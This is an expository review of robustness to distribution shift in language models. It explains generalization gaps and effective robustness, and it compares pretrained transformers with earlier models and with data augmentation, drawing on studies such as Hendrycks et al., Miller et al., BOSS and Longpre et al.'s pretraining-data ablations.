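# Pretraining and Data Augmentation as Sources of Robustness to Distribution Shift in Language Models

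## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data to which people later apply it. For example, suppose developers train a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative, on several thousand hand-labeled film reviews, and it labels most new film reviews correctly. A company then runs the same classifier on tweets about its products. Tweets are short and full of slang, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that their writers tend to convey opinions through emotion more than film reviewers do. The classifier makes more mistakes on the tweets than it did on film reviews.

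Distribution shift occurs when P(X, Y), the probability of encountering input X (here a text) paired with correct output Y (its label), differs between training and use. Researchers call data from the same source as the labeled training set in-distribution (ID) and data from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD). The ID score comes from examples held back from training, so it measures performance on new texts from the same source. Much work on language assumes that only the texts change and that the correct label for any given text stays the same, a case known as covariate shift. This is only approximately true, since "This is sick" may be praise from a skateboarder and a complaint from a restaurant customer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalize to test data that bears no resemblance to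 its training data, and that a model that handles one reasonable shift may still fail on another.

The shifts that matter most for language are changes of domain, genre and time. Domain is subject matter, which changes when a model trained on sentences about everyday photographs is given clinical notes. Genre is the kind of writing, which depends on who writes it and for whom. Li and colleagues contrast the formal language of academic papers with the loose spelling of online reviews. Text written after the training data was collected contains new names, events and usages. Real cases mix these changes. For example, the tweets above differ from the reviews in genre, partly in domain, and probably in date.

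All of these are natural distribution shifts, which arise in real text that nobody has altered. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, someone edits a test example by swapping letters or substituting synonyms until a particular model gets it wrong. Researchers measure robustness to attacks by the share of examples on which the edits succeed, and robustness to natural shift by how far the usual score drops on the new data.

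Developers have two broad ways to limit that drop, pretraining and data augmentation. In pretraining, they train the model on a very large general collection of text before it sees any labeled reviews, typically to predict missing or upcoming words. This exposes the model to a wider range of language. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on labeled examples of one task. Data augmentation adds altered or generated examples to the training data, such as copies of the reviews with some words replaced by synonyms, so that the model learns the task from a wider set of examples. Comparing the two methods requires a measure of the drop that treats different models fairly, which is hard to find.

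### Tasks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from four tasks. Sentiment analysis, described above, is scored by accuracy, the share of correct labels. In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither; the score is again accuracy. In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must copy out the part of the passage that answers the question. Because an answer can be partly right, researchers use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer) and recall (the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "in March 1912" and the model returns "March 1912", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

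Speech recognition turns audio into text and is scored by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If a speaker says "the clinic opens at nine" and the recognizer outputs "the clinic opened nine", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, a WER of 40%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the recognizer inserts enough extra words.

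Researchers usually create a natural shift by pairing datasets that share a task and a set of labels. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned sentiment models on SST-2, a set of single sentences with positive or negative labels, and tested them on IMDb, a set of whole film reviews. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the ID data. Their 15 OOD sets included questions on New York Times articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and medical articles. This approach is convenient, but two datasets rarely differ in only one way. SST-2 and IMDb both concern films, but IMDb's texts are paragraphs rather than single sentences, and Liu and colleagues traced their models' difficulty on this pair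 to length.

### The generalization gap and effective robustness

The generalization gap is a model's ID score minus its OOD score. A classifier that labels 90% of film reviews and 76.4% of tweets correctly has a gap of 13.6 points. For someone who already owns the classifier this is useful, since it tells them how far to discount the advertised score. (With WER the same subtraction gives a negative number when the recognizer does worse on new audio.)

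The gap is much less useful for ranking models, because OOD performance depends heavily on ID performance. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) took 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and plotted their accuracy on a freshly collected test set against their accuracy on the original one. The points lay almost exactly on one line. Every model did worse on the new photographs, by an amount predictable from its original accuracy. A model that improves on the shifted data might therefore just be more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues proposed counting only the accuracy above what the line predicts, which they called effective robustness.

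To compute it, one first chooses a group of baseline models and scores each of them on both test sets. One then transforms every score p, written as a fraction, into logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and fits a straight line to the transformed scores, with slope a and intercept b. For any model at all, the definition is then

effective robustness = OOD score − sigmoid(a × logit(ID score) + b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit and turns the prediction back into an ordinary score. The reason for the transformation is that accuracy stops at 100%, so equal steps become harder to gain near the top. On the logit scale the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%, and the points line up better. Some researchers use the probit, a closely related curve derived from the normal distribution. Neither transformation accepts a score above 100%, so WER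 does not fit the formula as it stands.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the baseline classifiers, trained on film reviews and tested on tweets, give a = 0.9 and b = −0.8. Model A scores 90% on reviews. The logit of 0.9 is 2.197, and multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.8 gives 1.178. The sigmoid of 1.178 is 0.764, so the line predicts 76.4% on tweets. Model A scores 76.4% on tweets, so its effective robustness is 0 and its gap is 13.6 points. Model B scores 80% on reviews, for which the line predicts 61.0% on tweets, but it reaches 68%. Its gap is 12 points and its effective robustness is +7 points.

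The gap doesn't account for a model's starting accuracy. A and B have nearly the same gap, but an ordinary model with B's 80% on reviews would have a gap of 19 points, so B has avoided a good part of that loss. An ordinary model's gap would also shrink from 19 points to 13.6 if the model moved up the line from 80% to 90%, even though it had no special resistance to shift. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, but it isn't robust.

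Effective robustness has the opposite problem, because it leaves out how well the model performs. The company with the tweets should choose A, which is right 76.4% of the time, over B, which is right 68% of the time. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is a model's OOD score after some treatment minus its OOD score before it. If B were the result of applying a treatment to A, its relative robustness would be −8.4 points, and the treatment would have made the model worse on the only data the company cares about. They thought a useful treatment should produce both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, which some of the image models they tested did not have. It is safest to report the two raw scores as well, so that readers can calculate the gap.

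### How far to trust the baseline

Subtracting a baseline makes sense only if the baseline is stable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models and a range of image shifts. On many of the shifts, a single line related accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the shifted one, for models as different as nearest-neighbor classifiers and modern neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line and almost never off it. A value of zero is therefore what ordinary improvements like these produce.

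The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy does not always hold. On images of tissue samples from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance on that task) to 95% on samples from a new hospital. With that much scatter, a fitted line is a poor baseline for effective robustness. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. An effective-robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with how well the line fits.

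The choice of baseline models matters just as much, and may matter more when comparing pretraining with augmentation. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with no robustness treatment, so that extra training data could show up as a gain. Awadalla and colleagues applied the method to question answering, using F1 instead of accuracy and over 350 models, but they fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models, all of which had been pretrained. Zero on their scale therefore means a model is as robust as a typical pretrained and fine-tuned model. Because the baseline already includes whatever pretraining contributes, the result cannot show that contribution. Measuring it requires including models without pretraining or comparing models that had different amounts of it.

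Liu and colleagues trained each model on subsamples of the ID data of many sizes, interpolated between the results, and compared models' OOD scores at the same ID score, so they did not need a global line. They also showed that an average over several OOD sets can mislead. In their sentiment experiments, larger pretrained models were more robust on average, but robustness fell with model size when the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. The larger models were better at single sentences but no better at long reviews, so they fell below the trend even though they had not become worse at either.

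### What counts as out-of-distribution after pretraining on the web

Tweets are OOD for a classifier trained from scratch on film reviews. If the classifier is instead fine-tuned from a model pretrained on a large part of the web, the pretraining data very likely included tweets, so they are new only relative to the labeled examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, suggest defining OOD separately for each stage of training, so that an input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may be ID for pretraining but OOD for the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The model then fails because it doesn't follow the instructions correctly, and more knowledge would not fix that.

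A classifier trained on film reviews may mislabel a tweet because its pretraining text had little slang, or because it learned from the reviews to rely on cues that tweets lack. More tweet-like pretraining text would be the natural fix for the first problem, and more varied labeled examples would address the second. A single out-of-distribution (OOD) score does not separate these causes.

Most experiments on text keep the simpler convention and define ID by the labeled training set. This convention fits poorly with zero-shot models, which work from an instruction or a question alone, without labeled examples of the task. Awadalla and colleagues placed such models on the same plot as the rest, with SQuAD as the ID axis, although SQuAD was not training data for them. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training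 Data*, found that this kind of comparison can be badly misleading. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with image models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models looked more robust, and with a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models did. This happens because a model tends to score lower on an "ID" set that does not match its own training data, so the line predicts a low OOD score, which the model easily exceeds.

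Their remedy is to use one ID test set for each training source and fit a plane in place of a line:

predicted OOD score = sigmoid(w₁ × logit(ID score 1) + w₂ × logit(ID score 2) + b)

When the formula included both ID scores, most of the apparent differences between the two groups of image models shrank. The same effect may not explain the position of zero-shot language models, but high effective robustness in a model that never trained on the ID set is somewhat suspect until someone has checked for it.

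The plane requires a test set that matches each training source, and for large language models such a test set is often unavailable. Wang and colleagues observe that developers frequently disclose little or nothing about their pretraining data, and Yu and colleagues worry that test material may have leaked into it. For models that combine images and text, *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between ID and OOD data "ill-defined". *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analyzing language models, reports that researchers work around the problem by collecting text made public after a certain date and treating it as OOD. This works for models whose training data ends before that date, but newer models may have trained on the same text.

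## How pretrained transformers compared with earlier models

Undisclosed pretraining data is a smaller problem for language models from around 2020, because their developers usually described the text they had used. Pretrained transformers had just displaced an older generation of models, and researchers could still run both on the same tests. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word by weighing how relevant every other word is to it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa is a later version that Facebook pretrained on more text.

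The best-known comparison is *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which tested thirteen models. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Most of the other older models started from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors in advance from a large body of text. A smaller network then learns, from the labeled examples alone, how to combine a text's vectors into one judgment. To combine them, Hendrycks and colleagues tried a plain average, an LSTM (a network that reads words one at a time and carries a memory forward) and a ConvNet (a network that scans short runs of neighboring words). The pretrained transformers were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of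 BERT) and DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT).

### Seven datasets and their shifts

The shifts came from seven existing datasets, and nobody edited the texts to make them harder. SST-2 and IMDb, the single-sentence and full-length film reviews from the previous section, formed a pair, with each serving in turn as the training set. The researchers split the remaining datasets using information already attached to the texts: Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product type, questions about news stories by newspaper (CNN or the Daily Mail), and NLI examples by genre (telephone calls, face-to-face conversations or letters).

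In the seventh dataset, STS-B, a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings, here multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Hendrycks and colleagues split the dataset by source into image captions, video captions, news headlines and sentences from news stories.

The table gives results for five of these shifts. In each cell the ID score comes first and the OOD score second. The first two rows are correlations and the rest are accuracies.

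| Trained on → tested on | LSTM on GloVe | ConvNet on GloVe | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news stories | 69.9 → 25.4 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.4 → 82.1 | 84.8 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
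| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 88.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The gap between pretrained transformers and earlier models was widest on sentence similarity. When the test moved from image captions to video captions, the LSTM lost 36.7 points and RoBERTa lost nothing. The transformers were less robust when the test moved from headlines to news stories, with RoBERTa losing 15.8 points and BERT Large 24.7, but the older models still did far worse. An LSTM on word2vec vectors, trained on headlines, scored −1.9 on news stories, so its ratings there were unrelated to people's ratings.

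Most models' performance changed very little on Yelp. People seem to praise and criticize Chinese and American restaurants in much the same words, and a shift this mild is not enough to distinguish robust models from fragile ones. The largest loss was 9.9 points, for the plain average of GloVe vectors on the shift in the table's last row.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported Amazon and NLI results only for transformers, so these results cannot be used to compare transformers with earlier models. On NLI, BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone calls, which it had trained on, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon, it handled closely related categories such as men's and women's clothing but struggled when trained on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews.

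### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test

The generalization gap reflects both the accuracy lost by training on a different kind of text and any difference in difficulty between the test sets. In the SST-2 to IMDb row, the LSTM and BERT Large each lost 5.3 points and the ConvNet lost 3.8, so by the gap alone BERT Large is no more robust than the earlier models. For the LSTM, however, IMDb is the easier test. It scores 91.3% on IMDb when trained on IMDb, but 87.4% on SST-2 when trained on SST-2.

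Hendrycks and colleagues trained every model on both datasets, so their tables allow a better comparison, between a model trained on SST-2 and the same kind of model trained on IMDb, with both tested on IMDb. The LSTM scores 82.1% when trained on SST-2 and 91.3% when trained on IMDb, a drop of 9.2 points from training on the other dataset. The drop is 4.6 points for BERT Large and 1.5 for RoBERTa. The two training sets differ in more than style, so some of the drop may have other causes. On this comparison the transformers do have an advantage, which the raw gap had hidden.

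The same check removes most of the apparent shift in the news questions. An older question-answering network trained on CNN stories scored 39.0 on CNN and 29.7 on the Daily Mail, but the same network trained on the Daily Mail scored only 30.8 there. Switching news sources therefore lowered its score by about one point, and most of the gap came from the Daily Mail questions being harder. BERT Large's gap was 7.4 points, of which the switch explains 1.4. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that these scores depended mostly on the test set.

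The IMDb to SST-2 row comes closest to measuring effective robustness, because the LSTM and BERT Base have almost the same ID accuracy, 91.3% and 91.8%. On SST-2 they score 79.9% and 87.6%, a gap of nearly eight points that the half-point difference in ID accuracy cannot explain. BERT Base's advantage depends somewhat on the older model chosen. A ConvNet on word2vec vectors, with 91.0% on IMDb, reached 83.0% on SST-2, 4.6 points behind BERT Base.

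Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can recognize text that does not belong to its task. They gave SST-2 sentiment classifiers newsgroup posts, sentences from translation datasets and other unrelated text, and used low confidence to flag text as unrelated. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, then counted how many genuine film-review sentences it flagged by mistake. Random guessing would flag 95% of them. On average over five kinds of unrelated text, the LSTM with GloVe vectors wrongly flagged 85.4% of the film-review sentences, BERT Large 30.5% and RoBERTa 43.0%. RoBERTa usually kept its accuracy best under shift, but it was worse than either BERT model at detecting unrelated text.

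### Pretraining or architecture

The paper's experiments cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, which its title credits. Hendrycks and colleagues included no transformer trained only on the labeled examples, and no LSTM pretrained on whole sentences as BERT was. BERT differs from the LSTM with GloVe embeddings in architecture, size and pretraining, and any of these could have produced the difference in the table.

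The older models also benefited from pretraining, since their GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 280 times as many as the roughly 3 billion in BERT's pretraining text. If the quantity of text determined robustness, the models that used GloVe should have been more robust than BERT.

A more plausible explanation is that GloVe pretrains only the word vectors, while BERT also pretrains the layers that combine words. GloVe stores one vector per word, so "sick" has the same vector in the skateboarder's praise and the diner's complaint, and the LSTM has to learn from a limited set of labels how context changes its meaning. BERT can already take account of context when fine-tuning begins. This explanation fits the results, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test it. They suggested that the diversity of the pretraining text, its amount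 and the word-prediction task itself might each contribute, but left the question open.

Comparisons among the transformers do little to explain their robustness. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance than small versions, so size is an unlikely explanation. DistilBERT was often less robust than BERT, the model it was trained to imitate. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to its larger pretraining set, but RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT's in other ways. Experiments that vary only the pretraining text better test whether the data made the difference.

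### Question answering on new kinds of text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, addressed the problem of unequal tests by building their own. They repeated the process used to create SQuAD, with the same interface, the same crowdworker instructions and passages of similar length, and changed only the source of the passages. They started with new Wikipedia articles as a control. Models scored within 1.5 F1 points of their original results on average, so repeating the process itself had added little difficulty.

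They then built test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. More than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the news articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The graduate students and postdocs among the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the questions were still answerable. The researchers checked whether the new sets had different types of answers, had more complicated sentence structure or required more reasoning, but none of these explained more than a small part of the models' losses.

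In this study, BERT's smaller drop on Amazon reviews is roughly what its higher SQuAD score predicts. BERT-Large fell from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on Amazon reviews, a gap of 11.9 points, while BiDAF, a popular network from before BERT, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, a gap of 21.0. Taken alone, these gaps appear consistent with the findings of Hendrycks and colleagues. But the scores of old and new models lie close to a single line, which on the probit scale accounts for 94% of the variation in Amazon scores (R² = 0.94).

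Hendrycks and colleagues lacked a control that was pretrained like BERT but was not a transformer. A version of BiDAF on the leaderboard comes close. It adds ELMo, word representations from an LSTM pretrained to predict words. It scored 85.9 on SQuAD and 69.2 on Amazon, where a line drawn on the probit scale through plain BiDAF and BERT-Large predicts 68.8. On these figures, pretraining made models much better at answering questions on both familiar and unfamiliar text, but gave them no robustness to the shift beyond what their SQuAD scores predict.

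Unlike Awadalla and colleagues' baseline, this line includes the older models, and BERT is still not far above it. On sentiment, by contrast, BERT Base clearly beat an LSTM of equal ID accuracy under shift, and the difference may come from the task or from the particular shift. BERT is still the better choice for a company that wants answers from product reviews, since it scores more than 24 points higher than BiDAF on Amazon, whether or not that gain counts as robustness.

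Some models did not fit the line. XLNet, a pretrained transformer that led the leaderboard, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times articles, where BERT lost about 2. An XLNet variant with almost the same SQuAD score did not have the same drop. Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of SQuAD alone. The best of them, Delphi, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others showed little or no improvement.

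### What pretrained models still lose

Once pretrained transformers were standard, researchers studied how much robustness they still lacked. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the original training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and added a total of 15 test sets from other sources. The best model was ELECTRA-large, a transformer pretrained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text, and its average score fell from 89.2 on the original tests to 74.6 on the new ones. The average score of people given instructions and a few examples from the original data fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

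Averages across tasks hide large differences between them. On the shifted data, ELECTRA-large beat the human annotators at classifying sentiment, 94.7% to 92.4%, but was far behind them at judging whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 37.9 to their 59.0 on a scale where 0 means guessing. Model size again made little difference to the scores. ALBERT-base, with about 12 million parameters, averaged 65.3 on the shifted tests, while BERT-large, with 335 million, averaged 65.8. All the models in this benchmark are pretrained, so it measures how much performance they still lose under shift, not how much loss pretraining prevented.

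Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that even this picture was too favorable, because most earlier tests used shifts that were too mild. They fine-tuned T5, a Google transformer, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, so moving from product reviews to film reviews, a typical test in earlier work, was hardly a challenge. On DynaSent, another sentiment dataset, it scored 47.4%, where guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33%. They then assembled BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets in five tasks, and found similarly large drops elsewhere. A model that scored 89.4% on its original natural language inference data scored 36.2% on one of the new inference sets.

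Yuan and colleagues are right that the IMDb test is easy, but DynaSent is too hard. It has a neutral category, which IMDb lacks, and it includes sentences that people wrote to fool a sentiment model, which makes it partly an adversarial test. Yuan and colleagues also chose their OOD sets partly because models did badly on them. BOSS is good evidence that pretrained models can still fail completely, but it cannot show how often they would fail on text that was not chosen for its difficulty.

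BOSS shows that OOD scores don't always have a linear relation to ID scores. On some of its dataset pairs, OOD scores rise steadily with ID scores. On others, they rise slowly until ID accuracy reaches a certain level, then quickly. On pairs of NLI datasets, the relation is often V-shaped, with OOD scores falling at first as ID scores improve and rising only later. Yuan and colleagues suspect that weaker models first learn shortcuts, such as checking how many words the two sentences share, and that only stronger models learn the task itself. Fitting a straight line to these nonlinear patterns would give a misleading figure for effective robustness, especially near the turning point.

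They next tried five methods that other researchers had proposed for making models more robust:

- Easy data augmentation (EDA) replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words at random.
- FreeLB adds small, deliberately unhelpful changes to the word vectors during training.
- Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model finds difficult.
- Label smoothing discourages overconfident answers.
- The ensemble method trains a model beside a deliberately biased one, so that it avoids the same shortcuts.

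None of the added methods beat ordinary fine-tuning consistently. FreeLB did best and helped on more than half of the datasets, though usually by small amounts. EDA raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.9% to 91.7%, but lowered it on DynaSent from 47.4% to 46.4% and on the main NLI dataset from 89.4% to 65.6%. The ensemble method reduced accuracy on almost every dataset, and its accuracy on Amazon reviews fell to 50.7%. For pretrained models, these methods contributed much less than pretraining had in the earlier comparisons.

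### Larger models and newer tests

Yuan and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned models with larger ones that received only instructions and a few examples in the prompt, including text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022. The fine-tuned models scored higher on all five ID datasets. Text-davinci-003 with ID examples in its prompt scored higher on nine of the 15 OOD datasets. It scored 74.9% on DynaSent, compared with 47.4% for the fine-tuned T5, but it scored lower on all three datasets that required identifying names of people, places and organizations.

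Yuan and colleagues concluded that large models are the better choice for OOD data, but the comparison favors these models in two ways. The benchmark's OOD sets were chosen partly because fine-tuned models failed on them, so almost any different kind of model would look good by comparison. And nobody outside OpenAI knows whether text-davinci-003 was pretrained on some of the test material, a possibility that Yuan and colleagues acknowledged.

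No like-for-like comparison of 2025 and 2026 models with BERT and its predecessors has turned up, though one may exist. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness evaluation as fragmented, with no common benchmark. Existing tests either measure something else or assume without checking that their data is out-of-distribution (OOD). *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) openly assumes that its two OOD datasets are new to the models it examines. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform for large language models, measures OOD robustness on 9,592 SST-2 sentences in altered styles, with substitutions such as "doth" for "do". This may be a reasonable test of whether a model tolerates odd wording, but the shift is artificial, and the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle real tweets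 or medical notes.

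## Amount, diversity and coverage of pretraining data

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa does not show which property of pretraining produces robustness. To find out, researchers have to vary one property and hold the others fixed. These experiments take a lot of compute because each data point requires pretraining another model from scratch.

### Amount of text and size of model

To keep costs down, Liu and colleagues used models that other researchers had already pretrained. These were three RoBERTa models, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and five BERT models, ranging from BERT Tiny with 2 layers to BERT Large with 24. They compared the models' OOD scores at equal ID scores, choosing training settings separately for each size of labeled training set.

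The 14 datasets covered three tasks. The NLI models were fine-tuned on one of two general collections of sentence pairs and tested on the other, on clinical notes, and on HANS, a diagnostic set on which a model that only checks how many words two sentences share is right half the time. The sentiment datasets were SST-2, IMDb and Amazon reviews of films and television. The question-answering models were fine-tuned on SQuAD or on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and their test sets included trivia questions, biomedical questions (BioASQ), and the news, Reddit and Amazon sets built by Miller and colleagues.

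| What increased | NLI | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, 10 million to 1 billion tokens | more robust | more robust | no clear change |
| Model size, BERT Tiny to BERT Large | almost no change | more robust | almost no change |

The table shows average robustness over the OOD sets for each task. In all three tasks, adding pretraining text or layers also let models reach a given ID score with fewer labeled examples, but it only sometimes raised OOD scores by more than the ID scores would predict.

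The question-answering column agrees with the leaderboard results of Miller and colleagues, in which better models mostly stayed on the same trend line. In one exception within the column, more pretraining text raised robustness when models fine-tuned on SQuAD answered the BioASQ questions. This may be because a larger sample of text usually contains more biomedical vocabulary, though Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

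The largest of the three RoBERTa models was pretrained on about a third as much text as BERT. The experiment therefore covers an increase from very little pretraining data to a modest amount, and it is weak evidence about current models, which are pretrained on thousands of times more. A larger sample of text is also more varied, so the three models' pretraining data differ in diversity as well as amount.

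In sentiment analysis, the exception is the shift from SST-2's single sentences to IMDb's long reviews, where larger models were less robust. A long review might praise the acting but judge the film bad overall, and SST-2 has few examples that show how to weigh one sentence against another.

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues show the same pattern on a smaller scale. BERT Large was 1.7 points ahead of BERT Base on SST-2 but only 0.8 ahead on IMDb. BERT's pretraining text contained many paragraphs, so the model had seen long text, but not long text with sentiment labels.

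### Removing one source at a time

To separate diversity from amount, researchers need control over what goes into the pretraining corpus. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a cleaned 2019 web crawl. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers, computer code and court opinions.

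To test diversity, they sorted the Pile's sources into nine groups and pretrained nine models, leaving a different group out of each. They then fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets, most of them OOD with respect to the fine-tuning data. The table gives the percentage change in score relative to a model pretrained on the whole Pile.

| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average, all question types |
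|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −3.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9% | −2.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
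| Academic papers | 13% | −0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Social (chat logs, subtitles, emails) | 1% | −0.8 | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

The amount of text removed from the corpus doesn't predict the drop in performance well. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, barely lowered scores on these questions, while removing books, 7% of the corpus, lowered them by 2.7%. Relevance to the test predicts the drop somewhat better. The model trained without PubMed lost more on biomedical questions than any other model did. Its academic score fell much less, although the two categories share three datasets of school science questions, so most of the biomedical drop was probably in BioASQ, the only biomedical dataset not in the academic category.

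But removing academic papers from the pretraining data did not hurt performance on academic questions at all, while removing general web pages hurt it badly. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many subjects that they already contain most of the academic knowledge the questions need. They conclude that a varied mixture often helps more than text chosen for the target domain. This would also fit RoBERTa's advantage, since by their count web pages made up 90% of its pretraining text and none of BERT's.

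I would put less weight on individual cells of this table than on its first row, which shows the model trained without Common Crawl. Cost limited Longpre and colleagues to one model per condition, and some cells look like noise, such as the one implying that chat logs and emails made the full model 3.5% worse at school science. The model without Common Crawl, however, did worse in all seven of their question categories. It also lost more on most unfamiliar material (8.0% on common-sense questions, for example) than on Wikipedia questions (3.2%), which are closest to the fine-tuning data. This suggests that broad web text improved robustness as well as general ability. Common Crawl is both the largest group and one of the most varied, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of amount from that of diversity.

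Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiments separate the effect of the amount of pretraining data from the effect of its content. They scored every page in C4 with a classifier that measures how closely a text resembles Wikipedia, books and similar sources. Removing the 27% of C4 with the lowest scores raised the average question-answering score by 1.2%, while removing the 27% with the highest scores lowered it by 3.1%, although both models had the same amount of text to learn from. Even a filter that discarded 54% of C4 left the average slightly above that of the unfiltered model.

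Filtering out toxic text had the opposite effect. Removing the 39% of pages most likely to contain insults, profanity or threats lowered the average by 2.7%, which Longpre and colleagues say may be partly due to the loss of data. But the quality filter removed more text without doing harm, so the loss of a whole register of language seems at least as likely a cause.

### The date of the text

Longpre and colleagues also varied the age of the corpus. They rebuilt C4 from web crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained one model on each version. They then fine-tuned the models on five tasks with dated examples: identifying which newspaper published an article, summarizing news, predicting the political affiliation of a tweet's author, classifying names in tweets, and deciding which of two AI conferences published a paper. On average, each year between the pretraining text and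 the test text lowered scores by 0.41 points. Each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test text lowered them by 2.84 points, about seven times as much.

On the newspaper task, accuracy fell when either the pretraining text or the labeled examples came from a different year than the test articles. On articles from 2016, a model with pretraining text and labeled examples from 2016 was right 89.6% of the time. With the same labeled examples, it scored 87.6% when pretrained on the 2013 crawl and 86.1% when pretrained on the 2022 crawl. With the 2016 crawl but labeled examples from 2010, it scored 53.2%.

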